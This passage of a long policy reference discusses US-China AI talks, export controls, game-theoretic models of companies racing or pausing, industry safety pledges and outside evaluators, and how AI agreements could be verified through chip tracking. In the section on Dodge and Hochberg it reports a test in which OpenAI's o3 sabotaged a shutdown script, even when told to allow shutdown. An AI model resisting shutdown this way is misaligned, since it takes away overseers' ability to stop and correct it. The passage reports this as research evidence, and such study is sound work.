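The plan could also provoke China before producing an agreement. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, warn that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or attack weak points in the chip supply chain. As of April 2025, they did not think Beijing saw AI that way. But McGuire's plan works by making China more afraid of American AI, so it would push Beijing toward that view.

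### Offering something in return

Export controls have bargaining value only if the United States would lift them. China has no reason to accept limits in exchange for chips if it expects to be denied them whatever it does, or to get them anyway. The incentive in Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" therefore depends on giving AI inputs only to participating states. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks, even though he reports that Chinese companies and officials repeatedly describe them as the biggest constraint on China's AI.

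The main objection is that chips sold to China narrow the American lead. The bargaining condition from earlier in this reference shows when that rules out a deal. Suppose the chips are worth g to the follower and handing them over costs the leader h, mostly in lost advantage. A deal is then possible if:

dV + c + c′ + g − h ≥ k + k′

The cheap race in the earlier example fell 10 short of a deal. Chips worth 25 to the follower would close that gap if the leader lost no more than 15 by supplying them. If the leader lost 25, the trade would only transfer value to the follower, and the gap would still be 10.

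For unrestricted sales, h is probably large, because the sales would remove most of the advantage in new computing power that the Institute for Progress projects for the United States. A safety limit could reduce h. If China had accepted a verifiable cap on training compute, it could use the extra chips to serve customers but not for larger training runs. The chips would then be worth a lot to China's economy and reduce the American lead by less.

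But if China later broke the agreement, it would keep the chips. Renting computing power to Chinese companies in data centres outside China would avoid this, because the United States could have the access cut off. Alibaba and ByteDance already train their main models in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American law long restricted the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. In November the Commerce Department restricted remote access, so the United States could now offer to restore it. China would have good reason to distrust the offer, since it would depend on data centres that the United States could cut it off from.

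Chinese demand for the chips on offer also seems weak. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in September that licensed chips still weren't moving. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, though he thinks they are probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right about the orders, the United States would have to offer better chips to get anything in return, which would narrow its lead more. In any case, the H200 is a poor reward for accepting limits, because China can already buy it without them.

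American policy is also hard for China to predict. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump says in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that he would sell only older chips and would accept selling none, but adds that China would then "make them themselves".

Brundage and Werner propose a different exchange. The United States would reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's authority, and both countries would accept commitments that each could check, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. They also want the United States to pay for work that benefits everyone, such as fixing flaws in widely used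 open-source software.

In terms of the condition above, reassurance could be very valuable to China while requiring the United States to give up very little. Its weakness is credibility. American companies and former officials argue openly for a lead large enough to set the world's rules, and Anthropic describes Chinese leadership in AI as among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. Even if one president promises restraint, the next may not feel bound by it.

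Brundage and Werner want to negotiate soon because they believe the controls only postpone the arrival of very powerful Chinese AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over the essential inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, waiting two years to widen the lead would weaken the controls by 13 to 24 percent. Anthropic is less worried because it finds little evidence that China's efforts to make its own chips will challenge American leadership. If Anthropic is right, the United States can wait longer before it makes a deal.

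### Refusing limits altogether

Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, make the fullest case against any agreement. They argue that China and the United States want incompatible world orders, so each will use whatever technology helps it to prevail. They expect a treaty to restrain the United States, where courts and regulators enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it.

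They also argue that no inspector could check limits on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein without any visible change. This argument comes from the AI-drafted part of their article, but they reach the same conclusion in the part they wrote themselves. They therefore think the United States should deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent, and develop AI as quickly as possible.

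Dodge and Hochberg's best historical evidence concerns enforcement. After the First World War, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. Perfect verification would not have helped, because nobody was willing to act on the violations. The same could happen with AI if a government discovered a forbidden training run but preferred to protect a trade deal. They also blame Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" for spreading technology and trained people that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. This warning applies more strongly to "Chips for Peace" if China joins, since China is already the closest competitor.

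Other cases are less favourable to them. The Washington naval treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty both eventually failed, but each restrained rivals with incompatible aims for more than a decade.

Their preferred policy also needs some of the monitoring that they say cannot work. They hold that computing time, models and talent cannot be inspected or capped, yet denying China chips requires the United States to know where restricted chips are and who is using them. They list several failures of this tracking. Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly went somewhere other than their declared destination, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls do have one advantage over a treaty, which is that they apply to sellers in friendly countries and do not require access to Chinese sites. But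 if the United States can trace chips well enough to preserve its lead, the same information could support at least part of an agreement.

Speed is the harder part of their policy to defend. They report that when Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be shut down, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in seven of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They take these results as a reason to stop such technology from spreading. The results are also a reason for the United States to be careful with its own systems, and going as fast as possible leaves less time for that.

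### Limits as a trap

McGuire wants tighter controls, as do Dodge and Hochberg, but they disagree about how being behind will affect China's bargaining. McGuire expects China to refuse real limits, while Dodge and Hochberg expect it to seek limits so that it can slow the leader and then cheat. China's public conduct fits either account. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and McGuire says China has long wanted a safety dialogue with the United States. None of this required China to restrict its own most advanced systems.

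McGuire describes a deep distrust of arms control in the Chinese military. He reports that leading strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union's position and contributed to its decline. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a personal sense of responsibility for avoiding catastrophe.

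These strategists may have the history wrong, since the Soviet decline began long before Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions. But their reading is a problem for advocates of pressure, who cite the same events as a success. An American government that presents its AI policy as a repeat of Reagan's victory tells Chinese leaders that the last country to accept such terms soon ceased to exist. McGuire's longer lead would add to Chinese suspicion, because the stronger side would be proposing the limits. The Germans distrusted Winston Churchill's proposed naval holiday for the same reason.

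McGuire's account of Chinese thinking supports his own policy, and military strategists don't speak for everyone in China. Anthropic, which also favours pressure, says that a growing number of people in China's AI companies and policy community are worried about safety, but that their safety practices still lag behind American ones. An agreement would probably need support from such people, as the Washington naval treaty needed Admiral Katō's support in Japan.

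### What the talks have produced

Between 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed several times to talk about AI, but much less often to restrict it.

| Meeting | Result on AI | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 2024 | Officials exchanged views | Nothing |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Statement that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons | One military use, with no checks |
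| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing signed | Nothing |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Nothing |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | A spoken understanding on military decisions and a plan for "joint guardrails" | Unclear |

McGuire says the United States sent technical experts to Geneva to discuss the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. This suggests that China would want chips or technology in return for any limit. That is a problem for McGuire's rule against discussing them, but it also gives advocates of exchange something to offer.

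The nuclear statement of November 2024 came closer to a safety limit. McGuire calls it sensible, but he thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Neither side had to slow its AI research, and a government that wanted to keep control of its nuclear weapons already had good reason to let people decide whether to use them.

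Around the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said that AI talks were possible because the United States was ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions. This supports part of the case for pressure, but it only explains why the United States was willing to talk, since China already wanted a dialogue. Chan also thinks that any kind of AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

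Formal negotiations were supposed to follow the May summit, but disagreements over their scope and timing delayed them, according to 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, a Korean report that draws on the South China Morning Post. The two governments then held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

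The U.S. and Chinese announcements of the September agreement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely and commit both countries to exchanging views on risks and benefits. Even the incident channel needs further work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

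The next exchange was due in November. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its controls, and three days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead despite the tighter controls, which suggests that McGuire's combination of dialogue and stricter controls is at least diplomatically possible. Nothing in the results indicates that the controls made China more willing to accept limits. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue that month.

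The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He said this would not affect their competition in AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

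Taken at face value, the understanding covers all major military operations, which contradicts McGuire's prediction that nuclear weapons would be the only exception. But it may require very little, because if a commander's approval of a whole campaign counts as human involvement, software could still choose every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

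Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. In the same remarks he promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States. In Shenzhen he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for countries to cooperate on safety.

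Xi's appeal required no concession from China, so it is weak evidence that China would accept a verifiable limit. Trump's refusal is more informative, because an agreement also needs the consent of the country that is ahead, which was the United States when he rejected international rules. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

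## Can a leading company bring its competitors to safety limits?

The United States and China have agreed to very few limits on AI, but one of the handful of companies that build the most advanced systems could try to change how the others behave. Anthropic is the usual example. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach describes it as a company founded to be the safety lab that would get its rivals to raise their safety standards.

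The argument for such a company is that it must stay near the front to have influence, which takes enormous investment. Rivals can ignore the safety rules of a company that has fallen behind. A company with the best models can show that precautions are compatible with commercial success. Its customers may come to expect the same protections from other suppliers, and lawmakers will ask for its advice. It also has the most capable systems, so it can study their dangers. If it dropped out, a less careful company might take its place.

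Dubach objects that after five years Anthropic, valued at $380 billion, has become the most aggressive of the leading developers, and is therefore the most likely to build the dangerous technology it warns about. Its investment adds to the race whether or not it influences its competitors.

A leading company could influence its rivals in several ways. They might imitate its safety practices. It might promise to slow down if they do, or support a law that binds everyone, so that no company has to fear being the only one to hold back. Or it might buy such a large lead that the others stop competing. Only this last approach resembles outspending a rival, and in the models of cheap compute, a growing advantage can make a race more dangerous before it becomes large enough to make the race safer.

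### When two companies would slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, shows when a conditional pledge could hold. In the model, two companies each choose how fast to develop, from zero up to a maximum speed, and each sees what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays within what that knowledge can handle. If it goes further, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

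As an invented example, suppose that racing at top speed raises a company's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that safety advances at half the top speed. If both companies race, each one's profits grow 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow 5 percent. Racing together is therefore better for them only if the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year.

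If its rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows to half speed loses 10 points of profit growth, so it slows down only if the risk is above 10 percent a year. Between 5 and 10 percent, both companies would prefer to slow down, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. The 5 and 10 percent boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the effect of a company's progress on its own profits, β is the effect on its rival's, and g is the safe speed as a share of top speed.

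The delay before rivals can see a company's internal progress also matters. In this example, a company that secretly races for a year gains a half-year lead before its rival can respond. The last column of the table gives the longest delay at which both companies would still keep pace with safety if they discount future profits by 20 percent a year.

| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | Could both pace themselves? | Could both race, if progress is visible? | Longest delay that pacing survives |
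|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | No | Yes | None |
| 5.5% | Yes | Yes | 8 months |
| 7.5% | Yes | Yes | 4.3 years |
| 12% | Yes | No | Any |

When companies can't see each other's progress, they can keep racing even at the highest of these risks, because neither learns in time that the other has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators, who shorten this delay by revealing a company's internal progress.

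The model gives little support to the idea that a lead compels a rival to accept limits. When the companies pace themselves, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, so the leader gives up its lead to cooperate. If its capabilities are already too far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, it won't wait at all. A leader also loses by waiting for a rival that never slows down, and in one example it ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. Development costs nothing in this model, so economic strain doesn't affect the companies' choices. They hold back because they fear a disaster and expect their rival to respond.

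At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and examines the underlying problem of trust. In its second model, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. Both companies race until a disaster occurs if trust is low, and almost certainly stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen, and better monitoring may at first make things worse because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

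### What one company's restraint is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a company could achieve by slowing down alone. In the paper's scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable.

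| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of this period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One nearly stops, two keep racing | 35% at the other two | Differs by company | 57% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
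| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If only two companies race, the chance is slightly lower, at 53 percent. In this model, a careful third company therefore does about as much good by holding back as by staying out of the race. The comparison is rough because, as Gan warns, the model does not estimate how much physical danger an additional developer brings. But it suggests that founding a safety-minded company needs some justification beyond the company's own good behaviour, such as its influence on others.

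Gan also separates the reasons for racing. Under a common rule, the industry would accept another month of delay if it reduced the total hazard, the sum of monthly risk, by 0.0025. A racing company would require a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025 of that. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The remaining 0.075 is the chance of losing the commercial prize to a rival.

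Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it when each company already counts all the danger it creates closes only 39 percent, so the average is 65 percent. These figures assume that racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the chance were 25 percent, the average would be 44 percent, so the prize explains less of the gap when the danger is smaller. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and reports having checked the results.

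How rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If it is worth less, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. UChicago Harris (2026) reports their conclusion that if one company credibly commits to more caution, its competitors should slow down too.

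Experiments have not settled this disagreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* identifies an opponent's behaviour as one influence on how safely people play. But that finding came from exploratory analyses, and the game's risk fell on individual players rather than on everyone.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a race becomes riskier as more companies join, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a disaster would hit them whether they took part or not. Giving every company more resources makes the race safer below that number and more dangerous above it. This offers some support for buying an overwhelming lead, if the lead drives competitors out, but investment that leaves the field crowded makes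 the race more dangerous.

A pledge might work better with a penalty for breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely. Either their peers or an institution punishes those that break it. This produces good outcomes in every short race the study considers, whereas punishing all risk-taking can do harm. However, the result may not apply to a catastrophe that harms everyone. In the baseline model behind this work, from *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but only they bear the risk.

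### Company pledges before September 2026

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that this might apply when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If every company kept such a promise, much of the competition that drives Gan's model would disappear. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and in November 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic.

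Imitation has a better record than competitive investment. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within the next eight months, and 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Investment does not explain this well, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was stronger than Anthropic's models at the time. Government pressure is a better explanation, since the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic's policy probably gave other companies a template, but it is hard to say whether they would have used it without the summits.

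A company that copies a policy also isn't obliged to keep it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026, it dropped that pledge and, according to Semafor, would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over them.

The models predict this for a company that expects its rivals to keep racing. The safety-minded company changed its policy in response to competition and did not change how its rivals compete. Defenders of the influence argument can reply that the new policy gives Anthropic a good reason to invest, because a large lead would let it pause, but that lead would not require anyone else to stop.

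### From a call to slow down to the White House accord

Amodei has also sought safety limits through law, calling in June 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced AI for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Bueno de Mesquita offers a less cynical explanation, though it doesn't require the company to be selfless. A company may want rules for the whole industry because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

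In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and Altman promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together.

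Shared alarm explains this better than investment does. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) adds that Amodei wrote his essay after researchers had left Anthropic and warned of existential threats. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the plans for evaluators alongside security incidents involving both companies' models. Altman's promise still looks like a response to a competitor, and Anthropic's size probably made a response more likely. But nothing suggests that he made the promise because OpenAI could not afford to keep up.

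On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Each company promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they follow human intentions
- a team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee to oversee the results

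The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although according to its text, it may make sense to write these steps into law over time. It also doesn't mention how fast companies may develop AI, which helps explain why Meta could sign even though Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown. Government involvement brought in companies that Amodei's essay had not persuaded, but the terms left out the limit he had asked for.

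Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. The accord could reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety research. In the model, raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The benefit would be greater if the companies did not respond by racing harder. The chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent with the same safety effort and a common rule on speed.

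### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. As Tom's Guide notes, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

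A stronger arrangement followed in October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, received company laptops, office space and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic gave up the right to block them and may ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

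OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

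In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether it follows its own safety policies. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI now treats the accord as its standard, it has replaced a pledge made in response to a competitor with a weaker promise to the government.

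OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

These details matter for pacing as well as for safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, evaluators help because they let rivals learn about a company's hidden progress sooner. Transluce will not be able to publish its findings on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its work cannot reassure Anthropic that OpenAI has slowed down. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, so its work comes closer to giving rivals that reassurance. Evaluators also acknowledge the limits of their science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human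 control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often reveal little about a model outside the settings in which researchers test it.

### Competition law, investors and outsiders

American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint pause in AI development could look like such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter joint testing and the sharing of safety information, even when they are demonstrably beneficial. When Anthropic raised the possibility in 2026 of a coordinated, verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cautioned that antitrust law might prevent it.

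Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle to safety standards than to a pause. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials assess qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards. A law that limited every company's speed would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves. A company that wants to slow down therefore has a practical reason to lobby for regulation.

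Investors are another constraint. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, and Anthropic now has public shareholders to answer to.

New companies can undo an agreement among the existing ones. In Gan's model, adding a fourth competitor leads the others to increase the share of their compute they use for capability research from half to nearly all. If companies published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race and would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. But companies release work late and keep some of it private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

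No Chinese company signed the accord, and a common rule that delayed American companies by 12 months would more than erase the eight-month lead that McGuire estimated. American companies that accepted his estimate would probably want Chinese developers to accept the same limit, but no American company can negotiate that by itself.

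## What verification costs and how long an agreement can last

Under an AI limit that bound both American and Chinese developers, each government would need a way to check on the other. Checking has been an obstacle to arms control for a century, and its expense is the smaller part of the problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree on limits because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other.

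Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why rivals fail to reach arms agreements, since a state can prove it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Inspections must make cheating likely to be detected without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or out-arm its partner. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, if inspectors learned nothing of military use, rivals would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

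### Inspectors who see too much

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially over Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office was in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

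Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, whom Britain refused to admit. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspections might expose dangerously low stocks of war material, which its First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how little Britain had, it might stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany.

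The British papers show that ministers worried about inspectors, but an air treaty might have failed even without that worry, because France also insisted that Germany remain the weaker power.

Better technology can ease the problem. According to Coe and Vaynman, talks on freezing nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later because satellites could by then do most of the checking. They also think a trusted third party could help, and that open societies are easier to check from outside.

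### What economic strain does to the trade-off

Suppose a state has promised not to arm and tries to do so in secret. Each attempt costs it k and succeeds with chance λ. A success becomes known at once, and a failed attempt comes to light with chance τ, which rises with better monitoring. Let S be what the agreement saves the two sides together, and G what the new weapons would gain the cheat compared with getting caught. Without discounting of future rounds, Coe and Vaynman's condition for good enough monitoring is:

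[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. As an invented example, let λ be 0.1, S 20, G 60 and k 2. Monitoring must catch at least 11 percent of failed attempts. If k, the cost of arming, is 3 instead, catching 6 percent is enough. A more expensive race also raises S, because the agreement saves more, and this lowers the required detection rate further.

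Economic strain therefore reduces the amount of inspection an agreement needs, which is an argument for outspending a rival. But a state under strain also has more to hide. Britain feared that inspection would hurt its reputation by revealing its low stocks. A follower in an AI race would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out, because they might report that it was close to giving up. A leader that knew this would have little reason to sign. The leader would worry instead that inspectors might expose its technology. Coe and Vaynman's model includes the cost of arming but does not make the danger of inspection depend on it, so the model cannot show which effect is stronger.

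How hard an AI agreement is to verify depends largely on what it restricts. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which a state could do quietly at many military bases. Limits on computing power resemble the ban on producing material, since large data centres are hard to hide and companies own most of them. Limits on AI research are closer to the ban on making bombs.

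Data centres still pose two problems that battleships did not. First, their chips serve customers as well as train new models. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to curb a costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Second, the machines inspectors would examine also hold the secrets a developer most wants to protect, including its models and training methods.

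### Counting chips and auditing data centres

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI smarter than people at every mental task), has published one of the most detailed proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

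Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best. The limit is so low because 16 of them, running at 40 percent of that speed, would pass the lower threshold in about 18 days, though they would need about five years to reach the banned level. Ordinary computers would not be an effective way to evade the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that delays and memory limits make hundreds of small chips far less useful than one large chip with the same nominal power.

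The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. It would track new chips from the few factories that make them. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, which carries the full risk of exposing secrets. Devices on the chips could later replace some visits.

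Chip limits alone would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would monitor them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. This part of the scheme is the hardest to verify, because developing an idea doesn't require a facility that can be inspected. China would also have to let foreigners question its leading scientists, and some Chinese strategists already regard arms control as a tool of the stronger side.

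Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they see no political will for it. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly finds that existing hardware could verify some agreements. It also finds that, with serious effort, rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years.

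### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware could reduce what inspectors need to see. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant security processor attached to each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules, without handing over the model. Negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty addressed a similar problem with a sensor that would recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing anything about the design of permitted ones.

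Each side would suspect the other of building a secret way around the rules into the devices. One remedy is to fit each device with two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc, and to lock the device if their outputs differ. Another is for each bloc to make the protective casing for the other's chips, so that each has a reason to make the casing hard to open. Aarne and Petrie also propose stationing observers from each bloc in the factories and testing a random sample of finished devices.

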